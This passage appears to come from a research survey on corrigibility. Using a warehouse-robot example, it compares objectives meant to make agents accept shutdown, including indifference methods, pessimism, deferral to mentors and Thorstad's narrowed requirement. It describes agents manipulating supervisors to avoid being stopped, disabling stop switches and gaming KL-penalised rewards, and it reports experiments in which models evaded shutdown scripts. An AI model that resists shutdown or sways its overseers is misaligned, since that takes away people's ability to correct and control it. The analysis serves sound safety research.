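This advantage mostly disappears when the objective is counterfactual. Under policy A, supervisors stop the robot at every spill, and the log records how those days go. But policy A's $V_f$ score depends on how those days would have gone if nobody had tried to stop the robot. The best policy's score can therefore lack data support even when the log covers that policy thoroughly. The same is true of Hudson's transformed goal, because it scores every action by what would follow a refusal.

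### Support against indifference

The stochastic intervention seems to avoid these problems. Halving the odds of a stop attempt lowers its probability on ordinary days from 10% to about 5.3% and leaves it at 100% on spill days. The score uses only outcomes in the log, doesn't depend on the scale's lowest value, and favours A.

However, it starts from how people really react, so the robot gains by changing their reactions. Suppose the robot could charm its supervisors into stopping it on only 2% of ordinary days. Policy A's score would rise from 0.697 to 0.724, so the robot would give up nearly 0.027 of a day's value to do this, whereas under the original $V_f$ it would give up nothing.

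This conflict is fairly general. Let $q$ be the weight that an objective gives to the case in which people want to stop the agent. Support requires the objective to put weight only on reactions that occur in the actual situation, while indifference requires $q$ to stay the same whatever the agent does to people. Suppose the agent can take one action that makes everybody want to stop it and another that guarantees nobody will. Support then requires $q = 1$ after the first action and $q = 0$ after the second, so no single value of $q$ satisfies both support and indifference.

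The argument assumes that the agent can make a reaction certain. If every reaction always has at least a 1% chance, a fixed $q$ has support everywhere, although the estimates are noisy and the rare reactions may come from unusual days. A more capable agent can probably push people's reactions closer to certainty.

Several proposals avoid the conflict but give something else up. Weights taken from a fixed reference policy are supported by data and beyond the agent's influence, but they describe how people react to a different agent. tailcalled's conditional repair stays closer to real behaviour but allows the lottery-ticket trick again. Hudson replaces the counterfactual about people's wishes with one about the agent's own refusal. The agent can always refuse, so it can create the missing data, but only by ignoring stop signals.

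Erasure events come closest to solving the problem of missing support. They hide the oracle's answer at random, so some answers are read and others are not, and the oracle does not influence the probability of either. This works because hiding an answer usually harms nobody.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* drops the counterfactual. Its objective adds up five scores, weighted so that the safety scores dominate the task score. The most heavily weighted score is +1 if the agent waits for a human decision and −1 if it disables the switch and acts or shuts itself off. The others cover access to the switch, truthfulness, reversible actions and the task. The robot can work out that waiting scores higher than disabling the switch without knowing the value of an uninterrupted spill day.

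If the designers have to learn the scores from data, the proven limit on the chance of a safety failure in a single decision grows in proportion to the errors in the learned objective and in planning. For the objective, the proof uses the largest error over all possible histories, so a single badly learned kind of case weakens the guarantee. The paper describes data coverage as the remaining challenge. A robot could also still influence people by mentioning only reassuring facts, and it would get full marks for truthfulness because that score requires only that every sentence be true.

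### Handing over to a person

An agent can do something close to declining to answer if someone is there to take over. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines this idea with pessimism. Its idealised agent keeps a large collection of world models and updates the probability of each as it learns. It then selects the most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95% of the total probability, and follows the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

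Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so a mentor sometimes acts for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent's own worst-case value, or if that value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of a handover falls to zero.

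Their safety theorem uses the two-worlds argument to protect people. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the robot locking the supervisors out. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation made before $E$ can count against this model relative to the true one. While it remains among the models that the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. With $\beta$ for the share of probability that the agent covers and $w_E$ for the initial probability of this disaster model,

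$$\Pr[\text{the agent is the first to cause } E] \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping this risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision could help by raising the probability of the true model and, with it, the probability of the disaster model.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem also depends on the assumption that every reward the agent receives is above zero by at least some fixed amount, which reserves zero for disasters that haven't happened. Their protection covers only new events. If a technician has once unplugged the stop receiver for repairs, "somebody unplugs the receiver" is no longer unprecedented, although "the robot unplugs it during a spill" still is.

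They argue informally that the agent wouldn't run experiments like the test by fright that Soares imagined. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize control of its reward signal to find out whether that pays off. The pessimistic agent would score the attempt no higher than it would score under a plausible model in which the operators dislike it. They don't claim to have settled this, and the agent needs far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models.

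The robot's choice also depends on how the objective scores a handover. If the warehouse leaves out handover days, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.90, as with trimming, so the robot chooses B and calls for help on half of all days. If a handover counts as a stopped day worth 0.1, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.50, so the robot chooses A. The second calculation uses only numbers from the log. It measures the performance of a robot that works where it has data and stops where it doesn't, which differs from $V_f$ but is probably more useful. The robot would still gain by treating a spill as familiar, so people would have to control the test for familiarity.

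### Learning when to ask

Developers often train language models with a penalty for departing from a base model that predicts human text, which sounds simpler than reasoning about worst cases. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty gives little protection in new situations. A careful predictor with no data on how people act in a situation must give some probability to behaviour they would never choose, and a reward-maximising agent can exploit that probability.

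They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and earned reward when the student, played by another copy, replied in a positive tone. They tried two limits on the teacher's total departure from the base model. Even the smaller limit allowed a complete switch to behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The trained teachers learned to say nothing, because silence often led to an empty reply, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Another model compared conversations and preferred the untrained teacher 85% of the time under the smaller limit and 89% under the larger one.

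One remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose one model of a supervisor gives a 90% chance of stopping at an unfamiliar spill and a 10% chance of carrying on, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator stops with a probability of 40% and carries on with a probability of 10%. The remaining 50% is the probability that it asks for help, and it measures how much the models disagree.

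With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. The sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite, so it asks less and less. But this limit still allows about one request per 100 decisions after a million decisions. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the method because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it.

Another line of work replaces probabilities over models with a measure of similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees only its mentor's actions, never the risk of its own. The objective is the product of the chances of avoiding disaster at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe per step has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster over 1,000 steps.

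One analysis of agents that can ask a mentor for help assumes that an action that was right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a Lipschitz limit on the loss. Even then, an agent must in general either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a disaster. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the frequency of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero.

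Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward. Their limit on the average loss per step shrinks roughly as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce it to about 3% of its starting value when $n$ is 1, but only to 53% when $n$ is 10. A robot with camera footage would have far more than ten dimensions unless somebody found a compact description of its situation. D'Amour and colleagues found much the same difficulty with overlap.

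*Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes simpler rules for current agents. An agent that can't confirm something it needs to know runs one limited check, then continues or hands the task over. Before an action that needs approval, it prepares everything, describes exactly what will change and waits. In the warehouse, an agent could test an unknown liquid once and then call a supervisor.

### Asking for shutdown only where it matters

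Thorstad narrows the requirement on the agent instead of the data. He asks for an agent that shuts down on request in specified circumstances $C$, doesn't try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, $C$ covers cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He doesn't object to the agent encouraging a shutdown, since that may be desirable when its actions are dangerous.

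Thorstad's requirement and trimming both leave some cases out, but they tend to leave out opposite ones. Trimming would keep the 900 ordinary days in the first warehouse log and drop the 100 spill days. If $C$ means a dangerous spill, Thorstad's requirement applies to those 100 days and leaves the robot free to do its normal work on the rest. This lowers what he calls the safety tax, the loss of performance that a safety measure causes. But if the designers meet the requirement with a counterfactual score, the share of scored cases with no support rises from 10% to 100%.

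Thorstad has a reason to expect good behaviour in these cases anyway. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about the harm should become more willing to stop. In the warehouse, suppose supervisors stop the robot only when carrying on would be worth less than a stopped day. Then $x$ is at most 0.1, policy A is worth between 0.72 and 0.73, and policy B is worth between 0.45 and 0.50, so this assumption nearly makes up for the missing data.

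The log doesn't fully support that assumption, though. Supervisors also stopped the robot on a tenth of ordinary days, and if exchangeability holds, those days would have been worth 0.8. So an attempt to stop the robot doesn't always mean that something is wrong, although it may be a more reliable sign at spills. Indifference methods can't use this evidence when they impose the wish from outside, because an imposed wish has no cause and carries no information about danger.

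Thorstad's dispute with Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar is also about an empty cell. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it covered. For every function that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely one that favours carrying on. With enough such alternatives, shutdown becomes improbable. Thorstad replies that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is extrapolating, with good evidence that current models often generalise well. Krakovna and Kramar treat the training data as uninformative about new situations, which is too strong an assumption for modern models. However, a shutdown request during a catastrophe may differ from familiar requests more than an albino garden snake differs from an ordinary one.

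Experiments haven't supplied data for this cell. Thorstad discusses tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which older models such as o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs to finish a list of maths problems. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so the results concern the ordinary circumstances that $C$ leaves out.

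### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Choice between A and B | Problem when an agent maximises it | Where it can still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | B | Dropped cases become free to cause | Reports on familiar cases |
| Overlap weights | B | The agent can shift weight by making people more or less certain | Comparisons in fixed data |
| Extrapolation with a penalty | B if the penalty is below 0.25, otherwise A | The data don't determine the right penalty | Mechanisms that engineers can test separately |
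| Worst-case bounds | A | Too much caution, and dependence on the bottom of the scale | Choices where a safe option is well documented |
| Stochastic interventions | A | The agent gains by influencing people's reactions | Forecasts of small changes in supervision |
| Random sampling | Depends on the measured value of $x$ | Somebody has to allow the dangerous case | Hidden forecasts and harmless interruptions |
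| Deferring to a person | A if a handover counts as a stopped day, B if it is left out | The agent gains if it can treat unfamiliar cases as familiar | Work that people can take over in time |

Deferral and worst-case bounds carry over best. They work better together because bounds give the agent a reason to avoid spills, and deferral gives it a way to respond when one happens anyway. Random sampling is the only remedy here that produces new data about $x$, so it is worth using wherever a mistake would do little harm.

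### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

Problems with maximisation show up most clearly across the theorems, scenarios and experiments. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows how an agent can exploit what a predictor can't rule out, and the agents that played silent teachers in their experiment did something close to this. Robots trained on fixed logs preferred actions that the logs didn't contain. Soares raised a similar worry with his scenario of an agent that notices people reacting to it.

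Trimming and overlap weights did very well in simulations, but here they lead to the wrong policy if spills are harmful. The simulations used fixed populations, so they couldn't test what happens when the method's user also decides who is in the population.

Theorems show that pessimism can prevent disasters. The benchmark experiments mainly measured reward, which heavy penalties sometimes raised and sometimes lowered. Low scores don't contradict the theorems, because a robot that stays parked would cause no spills but would still do badly on most of those benchmarks.

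Deferral is much better developed in theory than in experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of trained models might stand in for the full set of plausible ones, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If the models all made the same mistake about a spill, an agent that asks for help only when they disagree would carry on without asking.
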